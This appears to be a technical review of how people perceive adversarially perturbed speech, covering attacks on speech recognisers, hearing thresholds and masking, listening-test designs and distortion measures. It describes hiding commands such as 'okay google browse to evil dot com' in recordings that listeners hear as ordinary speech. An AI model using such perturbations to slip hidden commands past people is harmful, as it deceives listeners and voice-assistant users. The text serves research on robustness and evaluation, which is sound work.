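# Human perception of adversarially perturbed speech: listening tests and whether models use sound people do not hear

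## Perturbed speech, speech recognisers and the limits of hearing

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. A computer can calculate a very slight change to a recording that makes the recogniser output words nobody said, while a listener notices little or no difference. In one well-known case, the speaker says "without the dataset the article is useless". People who play the altered recording still hear that sentence, but the recogniser transcribes it as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

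The case comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). Both recordings are on a web page with the same title, where Carlini and Wagner call the difference subtle and ask visitors to listen closely for it. The recogniser was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. For their main test, they took 100 speech recordings, picked ten wrong sentences at random for each, and got DeepSpeech to output all 1,000 sentences exactly.

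In symbols, a recording x is a long list of numbers, and someone adds to it a second list of the same length, δ:

x′ = x + δ

For an input x, the recogniser outputs the text f(x). The change δ is an adversarial perturbation if it makes a correct output wrong, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Perturbed speech is an ordinary recording with such a change. A perturbation is targeted if its maker chose the wrong words beforehand. It must then satisfy f(x′) = y, where y is the chosen phrase and differs from f(x). Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the output matched y letter for letter. An untargeted perturbation is less interesting because it often causes only spelling mistakes, as Qin, Carlini and colleagues point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019).

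Papers on the subject usually add that δ should be small or that x′ should sound like x, and these two conditions are easy to confuse. A program can check whether δ is small, but finding out whether two recordings sound alike requires asking listeners.

### From sound to words

Most recognisers in this literature work on recordings with 16,000 samples per second. A recording at that rate can hold frequencies up to half the rate, 8,000 Hz, whereas a young person with good hearing can detect tones up to about 20,000 Hz. So hardly anything in such a file is too high-pitched to hear. When researchers call part of it inaudible, they mean that it is too faint, or that a louder sound covers it. (There are also attacks that play ultrasound to a microphone. These depend on distortion inside the microphone, as Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech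 Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), and are a different matter.)

The recogniser then cuts the samples into short, overlapping frames and measures the spectrum of each, which is the amount of energy at each frequency. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is typical. It takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and sums the energy in 80 frequency bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands follow the Mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as people judge pitch, and the recogniser takes the logarithm of each sum. This turns one second of sound from 16,000 samples into 100 columns of 80 numbers. The process borrows a little from human hearing, but it doesn't remove sounds that a louder sound would keep a person from hearing.

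The front end has changed little since. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR as using 128 bands with the same windows. IBM's Granite 5.0 TurboCTC starts from 80 bands at 100 frames per second, as Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues report in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026). Both models then condense the frames to 12.5 steps per second, or one every 80 milliseconds (the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives the figure for Qwen).

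The path from spectrum to words has changed a great deal. Older hybrid systems split it between an acoustic model and a decoder. The usual example is Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that many researchers used around 2018, and *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes it clearly. The acoustic model, a neural network, estimates how probable each speech sound is in each frame. The decoder then searches for the word sequence that best fits those estimates, given a statistical model of which words tend to follow which. If the transcript is wrong, one can at least check the acoustic model's output to see which speech sounds it rated most probable.

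An end-to-end model replaces most of this with one network that learns to turn sound into text. DeepSpeech, an early example, outputs probabilities for the letters of the alphabet for each of 50 frames per second, and a simple rule merges repeats and blanks into words. Whisper has an encoder that processes the spectrum and a decoder that generates text piece by piece from the sound and the text so far. The same network now learns about both sound and language, and what it has learned about language can override the sound. Radford and colleagues report that early versions of Whisper tended to insert speakers' names that could not be known from the recording, because many training transcripts contained such names.

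Speech recognisers have recently begun to use a large language model as the decoder. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues maintain a public ranking of recognisers, described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). In the March 2026 version, six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings had this design. Some of these systems do more than transcribe. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of audio language models, one of which also answers questions about music and background sounds. Most of these systems have a separate audio encoder in front of the language model, but Google's Gemma-4-12B does not. It cuts the raw waveform into pieces of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and passes each piece into the language model through a single linear step.

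In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear predictors on the activations at each of Gemma's 48 layers. The predictors could not recover voice pitch at the input but recovered it almost fully by layer 4, and they recovered speech sounds best at layer 11. So the network builds its own analysis of the waveform, and nobody fixed in advance which acoustic details it can use. The predictors show only that the information is present, and Rahul and colleagues say they have not tested whether the model uses it.

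Because of these differences, older listening tests on Kaldi or DeepSpeech may not carry over to a 2026 model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that recognisers, including those of the Whisper family, still make errors on audio close to clean speech, and adds that automatic measures alone cannot establish whether people notice the perturbations. Protopopov (2026) writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that listeners can typically detect perturbations that have to survive being played through a loudspeaker in a room.

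### Word error rate

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate. One counts the fewest substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) of words that turn the correct text into the transcript, and divides by the number of words N in the correct text:

word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

In the opening example, the speaker says seven words, the transcript also has seven, and none of them match. That is seven substitutions, so the word error rate is 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions also count as errors.

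The word error rate for perturbed speech depends on which text counts as correct. Qin and colleagues report a rate of 4.47% for their clean recordings, measured against what the speakers said, and 0% for the perturbed ones, measured against the target phrases. The 0% means that every attack succeeded.

The error rate also depends heavily on the material. Granite 5.0 TurboCTC gets 1.32% on clean audiobook recordings and 9.93% on a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. Spelling and punctuation can also affect the rate. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before counting errors lowered it by up to half on some collections, without changing the words recognised.

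Speech recognisers can make fewer errors than people on clean audiobooks. Radford and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.4% for the best system of 2021 and 5.8% for human transcribers. But models that were trained only on that audiobook collection and matched a person on it made about twice as many errors as the person on other recordings. An equal score is therefore weak evidence that a model and a listener use the same cues.

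### Decibels

Engineers state the size of δ in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. For amplitude, which is how far the wave swings, the formula is

20 × log₁₀(amplitude of δ / amplitude of x)

A perturbation at −32 dB has about one fortieth the amplitude of the original sound (10^(−32/20) ≈ 0.025). Each further drop of 20 dB divides the amplitude by ten.

Carlini and Wagner's first set of perturbations averaged −31 dB, which they liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Ninety-five percent of the perturbations were between −15 dB, more than a sixth of the amplitude of the speech, and −45 dB, less than a hundredth. Their measure compares the largest sample of δ with the largest sample of x. Many other papers instead give a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the original sound relative to the power of δ, so a higher number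 means a weaker perturbation.

Neither figure reflects the frequencies at which δ has its energy or what the speaker is saying at that moment, though both greatly affect how audible δ is.

### What people cannot hear

Even in silence, a sound has to reach a certain level before anyone hears it. This threshold in quiet depends strongly on frequency. Qin and colleagues use an approximation that puts it at about 23 dB at 100 Hz, about 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB near 3,300 Hz, where hearing is keenest. These decibels are relative to a fixed pressure, close to that of the faintest 1,000 Hz tone a young person can detect. The figures are averages, and people differ. Sensitivity to high frequencies also declines with age, and the threshold is only the level at which a listener responds some set share of the time. A sound file has no loudness until someone plays it, so a statement that part of a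 file lies below the threshold in quiet assumes a playback volume, which a listener with headphones can turn up.

A second limit is frequency masking, in which a loud sound raises the hearing threshold for sounds at nearby frequencies. Someone who can just hear a cat scratching at 10 dB in a silent room might need the scratching to reach 26 dB when a vacuum cleaner is running, which is 16 dB of masking. Masking arises largely in the inner ear, which splits sound into overlapping frequency bands and is poor at separating two sounds within the same band. A loud sound also masks frequencies above its own more readily than those below. MP3 compression exploits masking by storing the masked parts of a recording coarsely, and some makers of perturbations use the same kind of calculation to put δ where the speech should mask it.

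Masking also works across time. After a loud sound, the ear needs a moment to recover, and a faint sound in that interval goes unheard. Estimates of how long this temporal masking lasts vary. Eisenhofer and colleagues put it at a few hundred milliseconds, but it depends heavily on the length of the masker. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli* reports that very short maskers had an effect for at most 20 milliseconds in its own experiments, while maskers of 100 to 500 milliseconds had an effect after a gap of 100 milliseconds or more in others. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that came just before it, though much more weakly. According to *PsyAcoustX*, a paper on software for hearing research, this effect may have more to do with attention, or with listeners confusing the two sounds, than with the ear.

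Researchers use measurements like these to calculate a masking threshold for every moment and frequency of a recording. A component of the sound is called inaudible if it falls below the hearing or masking threshold in such a model of hearing. The model predicts what an average listener would hear, so a particular listener may still hear a component classed as inaudible.

Inaudible sound is different from sound that people hear but do not need in order to follow speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues put the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, while the recogniser's input runs from 0 to 8,000 Hz. A hiss at 7,000 Hz may be audible without affecting which words a person understands.

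### Perturbed speech and obfuscated commands

Perturbed speech is one of two kinds of sound used in these listening tests. The two are easy to confuse because in both a machine outputs words that a person does not hear. Perturbed speech is made by adding sound to an ordinary recording. Listeners understand the recording as before but the model's output changes, so the model is sensitive to a difference that people may not hear, or may hear and disregard.

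An obfuscated command sounds like noise to people, but a speech recogniser still transcribes it. Its maker alters the audio to remove what people need to understand the words, while keeping enough of what the recogniser measures. Carlini had worked on such sounds before 2018 under the name "hidden voice commands". Carlini and Wagner stress that the earlier method had to synthesise new audio and could not modify an existing recording. Schönherr and colleagues say that most of the results were unintelligible but might still make an attentive listener suspicious.

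These are opposite mismatches between model and listener, and they are evidence for different things. A listener may hear all of the noise in an obfuscated command and still find no words in it. Such a command can therefore show that a recogniser does not need some cues that people depend on, but it cannot by itself show that the recogniser uses sound beyond human hearing. Perturbed speech could in principle show that, provided that people cannot hear what someone has added.

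The first question is whether people can hear the change. If they can, the perturbation may still be a security problem, but it is little evidence about whether models use inaudible sound. Even if they cannot, a recogniser might respond to an inaudible change computed specially for it and yet rely on nothing inaudible when it transcribes ordinary speech. Some researchers think that models do rely on inaudible patterns in ordinary speech, because these patterns help to predict the right answer. Testing this requires examining what the model does with ordinary recordings as well as perturbed ones.

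## How listening tests measure whether a change is audible

Whether people hear a change depends partly on what the experimenter asks them to do. Someone who hears a single clip of perturbed speech may notice nothing odd, yet identify it immediately when they can compare it with the clean recording. So when a paper calls a change imperceptible, its test may show that listeners did not notice the change, that they could not distinguish the two versions, or only that they found the quality acceptable. Papers on obfuscated commands usually claim that listeners did not understand the words.

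Some papers don't test whether listeners can hear the change. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) reviewed how earlier studies had checked their perturbations. Several had only limited or measured the size of the change. Five had people do the same task as the model, but four of those reported nothing about how the perturbed clips sounded. Correct answers on that task don't show that the change was inaudible, because a listener who recognizes "stop" in a perturbed recording may also hear hiss.

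| Design | What the listener does | Result of pure guessing | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Hears one clip and says whether it contains noise | "Yes" equally often to clean and perturbed clips | Not noticed |
| Same or different | Hears two clips and says whether they are identical | "Different" equally often to identical and non-identical pairs | Not distinguishable |
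| Two-alternative forced choice | Hears both versions and says which is perturbed | 50% correct | Not distinguishable |
| ABX | Hears A, B and X, and says which of the two X is | 50% correct | Not distinguishable |
| MUSHRA | Rates several versions from 0 to 100 against the original | Same average for the hidden original and the perturbed version | Acceptable |
| Mean opinion score | Rates a clip, usually from 1 to 5 | Same average for clean and perturbed clips | Acceptable |
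| Free transcription | Writes down the words | Close to 0% correct | Not understood |

### One clip at a time

In a yes/no test, the experimenter plays one clip and asks a question such as "is there noise?" This resembles everyday listening, because people who hear an altered recording rarely have the original to compare it with.

A test that asks listeners whether they hear noise in a clip needs clean clips as well as perturbed ones. Real recordings contain breath, hiss and room sound, and listeners differ in how much of this they count as noise and how sure they must be before saying yes. The percentage of yes answers on perturbed clips therefore depends on how readily people say yes as well as on what they can hear.

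Signal detection theory separates the two. In this theory, which *Beyond detection rate* explains in a short primer, every clip gives the listener some amount of evidence for noise. The amount varies, and even a clean clip sometimes gives a lot. The listener says yes when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion. A yes to a perturbed clip is a hit, and a yes to a clean clip is a false alarm. Sensitivity is then

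d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. This makes d′ the distance between the average evidence from perturbed clips and the average evidence from clean ones. A listener with a d′ of 0 cannot tell them apart. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a psychology paper on detection, also gives the usual formula for the criterion:

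c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A positive c means the listener is reluctant to say yes. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so the paper adds half a response to the count in those cases.

A hypothetical listener with a d′ of 1 and a strict criterion calls a clip noisy only if the evidence for noise is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average for clean clips. This listener calls about 7% of clean clips and 31% of perturbed clips noisy. The z values are −1.5 and −0.5, which give a d′ of 1 and a c of 1. A paper could accurately report that the listener found no noise in 69% of the perturbed clips, and most readers would conclude that the perturbation is nearly inaudible. If the listener relaxed the criterion by two standard deviations, they would call about 69% of clean clips and 93% of perturbed clips noisy, with no change in hearing.

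### Comparing clips

Two-alternative forced choice largely removes this problem. The listener hears the clean and the perturbed version in random order and has to say which is perturbed. Being cautious is no longer an option, because one of the two answers must be right. The expected score is

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The √2 appears because the listener compares two clips and the evidence from each varies independently. For a d′ of 1 the formula gives about 76%. So the listener who called only 31% of perturbed clips noisy can pick them out about three times in four.

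In a same-or-different test, listeners can respond to any difference between two clips, including one that nobody would describe as noise, whereas some other tests require them to know what to listen for. People differ in how large a difference must be before they say "different", so the experimenter has to include pairs of identical clips and compare the answers with those for pairs in which one clip was changed.

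ABX also lets the listener use any difference, and it has a fixed chance level. It is harder than forced choice, though. Suppose that the invented listener first decides which of A and B is perturbed, and gets this right 76% of the time. The listener then decides whether X sounds perturbed, and with a neutral criterion gets this right 69% of the time. The final answer is correct if both judgements are right or both are wrong:

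0.76 × 0.69 + 0.24 × 0.31 ≈ 0.60

Percentages from two papers are not comparable unless the test designs match. A score of 60% in an ABX test can reflect the same sensitivity as 76% in forced choice, though replaying the clips may help a listener do better than the simple model behind these figures predicts.

### Ratings and transcripts

People can hear a change clearly and not mind it, so a good rating supports only the claim that the quality is acceptable. In the simplest rating test, each listener hears one clip without the original and grades it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average of these grades is the mean opinion score. It means little unless the same listeners also grade clean recordings, which may score well below 5 too.

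*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes software that offers two other versions of the test, both of which include a comparison. In one, the listener hears the original and then the processed clip, and grades the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (inaudible). Listeners know which clip is the original, so they may report damage because they expect it. In the other, the clips play in random order without labels, and the listener rates how much worse or better the second is than the first, from −3 to 3. In both versions, the listener occasionally hears the original twice.

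Free transcription tests whether listeners can write down the words they hear. A correct transcript of perturbed speech shows that the listener could still make out the words, but not whether the change was audible. A failed transcript of an obfuscated command is weak evidence that the listener did not understand it, because people often understand more than they can write down. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, call transcription an "insensitive" test. In their forced-choice experiments, people extracted some meaning from commands that earlier listeners had failed to transcribe.

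### When listeners find no difference

Suppose a listener gets 10 of 20 ABX trials right. That is the chance level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. The result is consistent with both guessing and a d′ of 1, which would give a long-run score of 60%.

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. An experimenter needs about 23 forced-choice trials to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the invented listener does better than guessing. ABX takes more than 150 trials because the listener's score of 60% is much closer to chance than the 76% in forced choice, so a short ABX test can easily miss a difference that a short forced-choice test would find.

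An equivalence test checks whether the true effect is smaller than a margin, which the researcher sets before the experiment as the largest effect that would be too small to matter. If the margin is an ABX score of 55%, a listener who is guessing needs about 600 trials to have an 80% chance of passing. This margin is less strict than it looks, because under the simple model above it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, and a listener with that sensitivity would be right 69% of the time in forced choice. It is probably better to set the margin in d′ and work out the percentage for the design in use.

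Most experimenters collect many trials by having each person do a lot of them, and answers from one person are not independent. Imagine 20 listeners who do 50 trials each. If two of them hear the perturbation every time and the other 18 guess, the average is 55%, which hides the fact that some people hear it perfectly. It also makes the usual interval too narrow. With m answers per listener and a correlation of ρ between answers from the same person, n answers are worth about

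n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,000 answers are worth about 290. Clips cause the same trouble, because one sentence may mask a perturbation much better than another. An analysis should allow for differences between listeners and between clips, and should show individual scores as well as the average.

A test may also be unable to reveal a difference, however many trials it has, because the room is noisy or the listeners are bored. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that publishes the main standards for listening tests, addresses this problem in BS.1116, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). Under this standard, nobody should accept a null result until the experimenters have shown that it did not come from an insensitive test. If every version sounds like the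 original, they may need to add trials with flaws that experts can hear and inexperienced listeners cannot. If all the listeners identify these flaws, the null result counts as evidence of transparency. Otherwise, the experimenters have to replace the listeners who failed and repeat the test. BS.1116 does not set an equivalence margin, so researchers still have to choose and defend their own.

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that nobody can verify imperceptibility, because an experiment would have to cover every combination of listener training, equipment, volume, ear sensitivity and background noise. They found that volume and concentration affected what they themselves could hear, even on fixed equipment. This is a good argument against claiming that no one could ever hear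 a change, but it does not rule out a narrower claim, such as that trained listeners in a quiet room at a stated volume had a d′ below some margin.

### The ITU standards

BS.1116 applies to changes so small that people would miss them without tight experimental control. The listener has three clips and can switch between them freely. A is always the original. B and C are the original again and the processed version, in random order, and neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which. The listener compares both with A and grades them on this scale:

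- 5.0: imperceptible
- 4.0: perceptible, but not annoying
- 3.0: slightly annoying
- 2.0: annoying
- 1.0: very annoying

A grade of 4 means that the listener heard the change. The analysis uses the difference between the grades for B and C, which averages about zero for a listener who is guessing.

Many of the other rules make small changes easier to hear. Switching between clips should take about 40 milliseconds, because memory for sound fades quickly. Listeners train beforehand, ideally on all the material in the test, and may discuss in small groups what they hear. A session has no more than 10 to 15 trials, lasts at most 30 minutes, and is followed by a rest at least as long. The standard sets the playback level for loudspeakers at 78 dB and strictly limits noise in the room. Headphones should sound as loud as the loudspeakers. If listeners adjust the volume themselves, the experimenters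 must report it, because the ITU does not know how this affects the audibility of some flaws.

BS.1116 also requires expert listeners. Experience suggests that 20 are often enough, but that more are needed when the changes are close to inaudible. After the test, the experimenters check whether each listener did better than guessing overall and may discard the data of those who did not. At the 5% level, about one in twenty listeners who only guess will pass this check, so a few passes in a large panel are weak evidence that anyone heard the change. ITU notes that the results do not describe the general public, which may be a drawback for someone who wants to know whether ordinary users would notice an attack. Expert listeners are well suited to testing whether a model uses sound beyond human hearing, because a single listener who reliably hears the change is enough to refute that claim.

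The MUSHRA standard, BS.1534, is for audio with flaws that listeners can plainly hear. Under ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the listener rates the processed versions together with a hidden copy of the original and at least two "anchors", which are copies of the original with everything above 3,500 Hz or 7,000 Hz removed. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are between 80 and 100, the results may be invalid.

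A barely audible perturbation falls in that top range. The rules for excluding listeners are also too loose for such a small difference. A listener can score the hidden original at 90, or even lower on up to 15% of the items, and remain in the analysis. A gap of a few points between clean and perturbed speech is therefore within the error that the standard accepts.

Recordings used with speech recognisers usually stop at 8,000 Hz, so the filter that creates the 7,000 Hz anchor removes only the top eighth of the range, where speech has little energy. The anchor is meant to sound clearly worse than the unfiltered recording, but it may sound almost the same.

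Vadillo and Santana also note that dedicated tests exist for small impairments. MUSHRA is poorly suited to showing that a change is inaudible, though it can show that a change is audible if listeners consistently score perturbed speech below the hidden original.

The standard for listening tests with paid online participants is the ITU's P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, last revised in 2021. It covers people who rate speech on their own devices and in their own surroundings, and describes such tests as complementary to laboratory tests. P.808 is mainly about mean opinion scores. Following it makes ratings more reliable, but they still don't test whether people can distinguish two clips.

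### Crowd or laboratory

Much of the evidence on perturbed speech comes from crowdsourced listeners, including a three-part study by Qin and colleagues. The greatest weakness of such tests is the unknown playback level, since a web page can neither set nor read the volume of a listener's computer (Vican, De Moraes and colleagues, 2025). *EasyEyes*, their paper, cites an Acoustical Society of America task force that reviewed remote hearing studies from 2020 and 2021. None of the 28 web-based studies used calibrated sound. Computer loudspeakers also tend to compress loud sounds, which raises quiet passages relative to loud ones.

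Room noise matters just as much. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB*, a paper on a free online tool for hearing tests, treats anything below 45 dB as quiet enough for auditory testing. If speech is played at 65 dB with a perturbation 31 dB weaker, like the average in Carlini and Wagner's first set, the perturbation reaches the ear at about 34 dB. Noise within the 45 dB limit could therefore mask it, particularly if the listener's headphones let in outside sound.

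Careful online tests often agree with laboratory ones. In *Web-based psychoacoustics*, Mok, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) screened online volunteers for hearing and headphone use and gave them classic listening tasks. The volunteers could detect a 6.1-millisecond gap in a tone, compared with 5.9 milliseconds in a laboratory study, and a 0.5% change in pitch, the same as in the laboratory. On these two tasks and two others that compared sounds at the two ears, their results differed from laboratory results by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. Online listeners did better than the laboratory group at recognising words among other voices, perhaps because the screening had used a similar task. In *Spectral consistency in sound sequence affects perceptual accuracy*, a study of rhythm, some participants repeated an online experiment in a laboratory and produced almost identical curves.

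These tasks show that online listeners can make fine distinctions when sounds are at a comfortable volume, but not that they can detect very faint sounds. Mok and colleagues also reproduced a laboratory effect in which people detect a tone in fluctuating noise. This is some evidence that online tests can work for perturbations hidden by masking, because masking depends mostly on the level of one sound relative to another, and turning up the volume raises both. Whether a perturbation is below the threshold in quiet depends on its absolute level, which an ordinary crowd test does not control.

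Crowdsourced ratings of speech quality are also reliable. Naderi and Cutler used their software to repeat a laboratory test of 50 kinds of telephone damage. The 0.95 correlation between crowd and laboratory scores came with a typical error of 0.24 on the five-point scale. In a separate test, different raters scored noise-reduction models on each of five days, and the scores correlated at 0.99 between days. But a high correlation is easier to get when some conditions are much worse than others, and an error of 0.24 could hide the whole effect of a barely audible perturbation.

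The main advantage of crowdsourcing a listening test is the number and variety of listeners. A laboratory panel of 20 experts may not include anyone who is especially sensitive to a particular kind of distortion. Crowdsourced listeners also use the equipment that people ordinarily listen on. Having more of them increases statistical power, but it reduces only random error. If background noise covers the perturbation for nearly everyone, a test with a thousand listeners will still give a misleading result, with a very narrow confidence interval around chance.

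Crowd tests are more convincing when they find a difference than when they don't. Noise, poor equipment and inattention mostly make a faint change harder to hear, so listeners who pick out perturbed speech under these conditions have probably heard the change. An exception is when a cheap loudspeaker distorts one version more than the other. If a crowd test finds no difference, the result is convincing only with evidence that the listeners could have heard something comparably faint.

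#### Checking headphones and attention

Headphones keep out some background noise, but software cannot directly detect whether someone is wearing them. *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that uses an illusion. Both ears receive the same noise, except that a narrow band of frequencies is inverted in one ear. People with headphones hear a faint tone, which tends to disappear over loudspeakers. About 80% of headphone users and 20% of loudspeaker users pass. Adding a second test reduces the share of loudspeaker users who pass to about 7%.

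Passing a headphone check is weaker evidence that someone is wearing headphones when few participants wear them to begin with. In *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, Wycisk, Sander and colleagues (2023) consider a test that correctly classifies 90% of headphone users and 90% of loudspeaker users. If only 18% of participants wear headphones, about a third of those who pass are using loudspeakers. This is close to a worst case, since most studies ask participants beforehand to wear headphones. People may also take their headphones off after passing, so the crowd test in *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) makes participants pass the check again every hour.

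Calibration is also becoming possible. Software by Vican and colleagues uses the participant's phone as a microphone to measure and correct the computer's loudspeaker in about three minutes. The corrected response typically varies by less than 3 dB across frequencies. The software does not work for headphones, which need special equipment.

Catch trials have an obvious right answer and identify people who are not paying attention. *SPHERE* (2026), a study of speech heard through two ears, includes one flawless clip and one badly degraded clip with each set of ten, and excludes anyone who rates the flawless clip below 4 out of 5. Naderi and Cutler measured how well scores agreed across their five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.71 for raters who had passed a similar check and 0.06 for those who had failed it, though the two groups differed in size. Passing a catch trial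 with severe damage shows only that a person is paying attention and has the sound on. Testing whether they would hear a slight change requires something like the difficult trials in BS.1116.

#### Exclusions and preregistration

Screening can remove a large part of the sample. In the listening experiment of *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, only 224 of 377 online participants passed the headphone check. Mok and colleagues deliberately made their hearing test strict enough that up to 35% of people with normal hearing would fail. In a group with diagnosed hearing loss, 19% still passed, most of them with mild loss.

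The reason for excluding listeners matters more than how many are excluded. Failing a headphone check has little to do with the outcome, but excluding people because their answers differ from everyone else's could remove the one listener who hears what the others miss. In BS.1116, the ITU calls this kind of screening "never justifiable". Software makes quick exclusions tempting. For example, the tool in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) discards scores during the test if they deviate beyond set limits. Researchers who use such a tool should state what the scores deviate from.

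Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect data, to guard against choosing them after seeing the results. Lepori and Firestone did this for all five of their experiments, each with 100 online participants. On average, 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality. When the researchers repeated the analysis with everyone included, every result remained statistically significant and in the same direction.

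## Whether computed distortion measures predict what people hear

Listening tests are too slow to run at each of the hundreds of steps it takes to compute a perturbation, so papers on perturbed speech often report a computed number, such as a signal-to-noise ratio, and treat a good value as a sign that people would not notice the change. Some of these numbers come from a model of hearing, but the most common ones measure only the size of the change.

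### Amplitude and power

The simplest measure limits how far any sample may move:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the change to sample i, and ε is a limit that stays the same however loud the speech is. One early study that Vadillo and Santana cite altered only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits that store each sample. This keeps the change about 42 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold. But if a quiet recording peaks at 5% of that maximum, the change can be as little as 16 dB below the speech's peak.

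Carlini and Wagner's measure, relative loudness, allows for the level of the recording:

relative loudness = 20 × log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

The result depends on only two samples, so a single click gets the same score as a hiss with the same peak amplitude that lasts the whole recording.

The signal-to-noise ratio uses every sample:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²)

The signal-to-noise ratio ignores when the perturbation occurs and at which frequencies. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations and speech with white noise of the same energy. They consistently rated the speech with adversarial perturbations as sounding better, especially at higher levels, so recordings with the same ratio can differ in perceived quality.

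The segmental signal-to-noise ratio deals with timing. A program cuts the recording into M short frames, computes the ratio in each, and averages the results:

segmental ratio = (1/M) × Σ (ratio in frame m)

The segmental ratio gives quiet and loud frames equal weight. For example, a recording might be half speech and half background, with the background 35 dB weaker than the speech. Adding a steady hiss 30 dB weaker than the speech gives an ordinary ratio of 27 dB, but in the pauses the hiss is 5 dB stronger than the background. The segmental ratio is the average of 30 and −5, or 12.5 dB, which better reflects what a listener in a quiet room would notice. Completely silent frames would make the average meaningless, so programs usually limit each frame's value to a fixed range, and the choice of range affects the result. The segmental ratio still ignores frequency and masking.

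### A listening test with one-second commands

Vadillo and Santana tested whether relative loudness predicts what listeners hear. They attacked a small network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes: ten commands such as "yes" and "stop", other words, and silence. They used universal perturbations, in which a single δ has to work on any recording of a given class. These must be stronger than perturbations made for one recording, which the researchers had tried first and judged "undoubtedly imperceptible". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the weakest perturbations, but it is still a fair test of the measure, because nearly all of the perturbations were quiet enough to meet its threshold.

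Vadillo and Santana took the customary limit of −32 dB from earlier papers on speech recognisers, where the average perturbation measured between about −30 and −42 dB. The limit therefore seems to reflect what attacks had achieved more than what listeners had reported. In ten of the twelve classes, over 90% of the perturbed recordings were below it. The exceptions were "up", with 89.2%, and silence, with 48.0%. The silence recordings are so quiet that almost any change is large by comparison.

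Eighteen people then listened to 12 clips each, about half of them perturbed. They named the command and rated how natural the clip sounded, from 1 (clearly an artificial noise) to 5 (clearly none). A rating of 4 allowed for ordinary noise from the room or a cheap microphone. The listeners named 94% of the commands correctly, and 9 of their 13 mistakes were on clean clips. But they gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of the clean clips and only 33% of the perturbed ones. If ratings of 1 to 3 count as hearing artificial noise, d′ is about 0.8.

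The recording's level had a large effect that this average doesn't show. The researchers sorted the recordings into quiet, medium and loud, and each person heard only one group. Among the quiet recordings, 86.9% of the perturbed clips got a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 2.2. Among the loud recordings, perturbed clips got a 4 or 5 more often than clean clips.

Each person also did six ABX trials, which gave 36 per group:

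| Recordings | Correct answers | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

Listeners were highly confident in more than three quarters of their answers about quiet and medium recordings, but reported low confidence in three quarters of their answers about loud ones.

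Why did people so easily hear perturbations that had passed the limit? A spoken command fills only part of its one-second file, and Vadillo and Santana measured the rest separately. They defined the vocal part as the unbroken stretch, from sample a to sample b, that holds about 95% of the energy:

Σ xᵢ² from a to b ≈ 0.95 × Σ xᵢ² over the whole recording

Everything outside it is the background part. In each part they computed relative loudness in the usual way and also with averages in place of the largest samples:

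average relative loudness = 20 × log₁₀(mean |δᵢ| / mean |xᵢ|)

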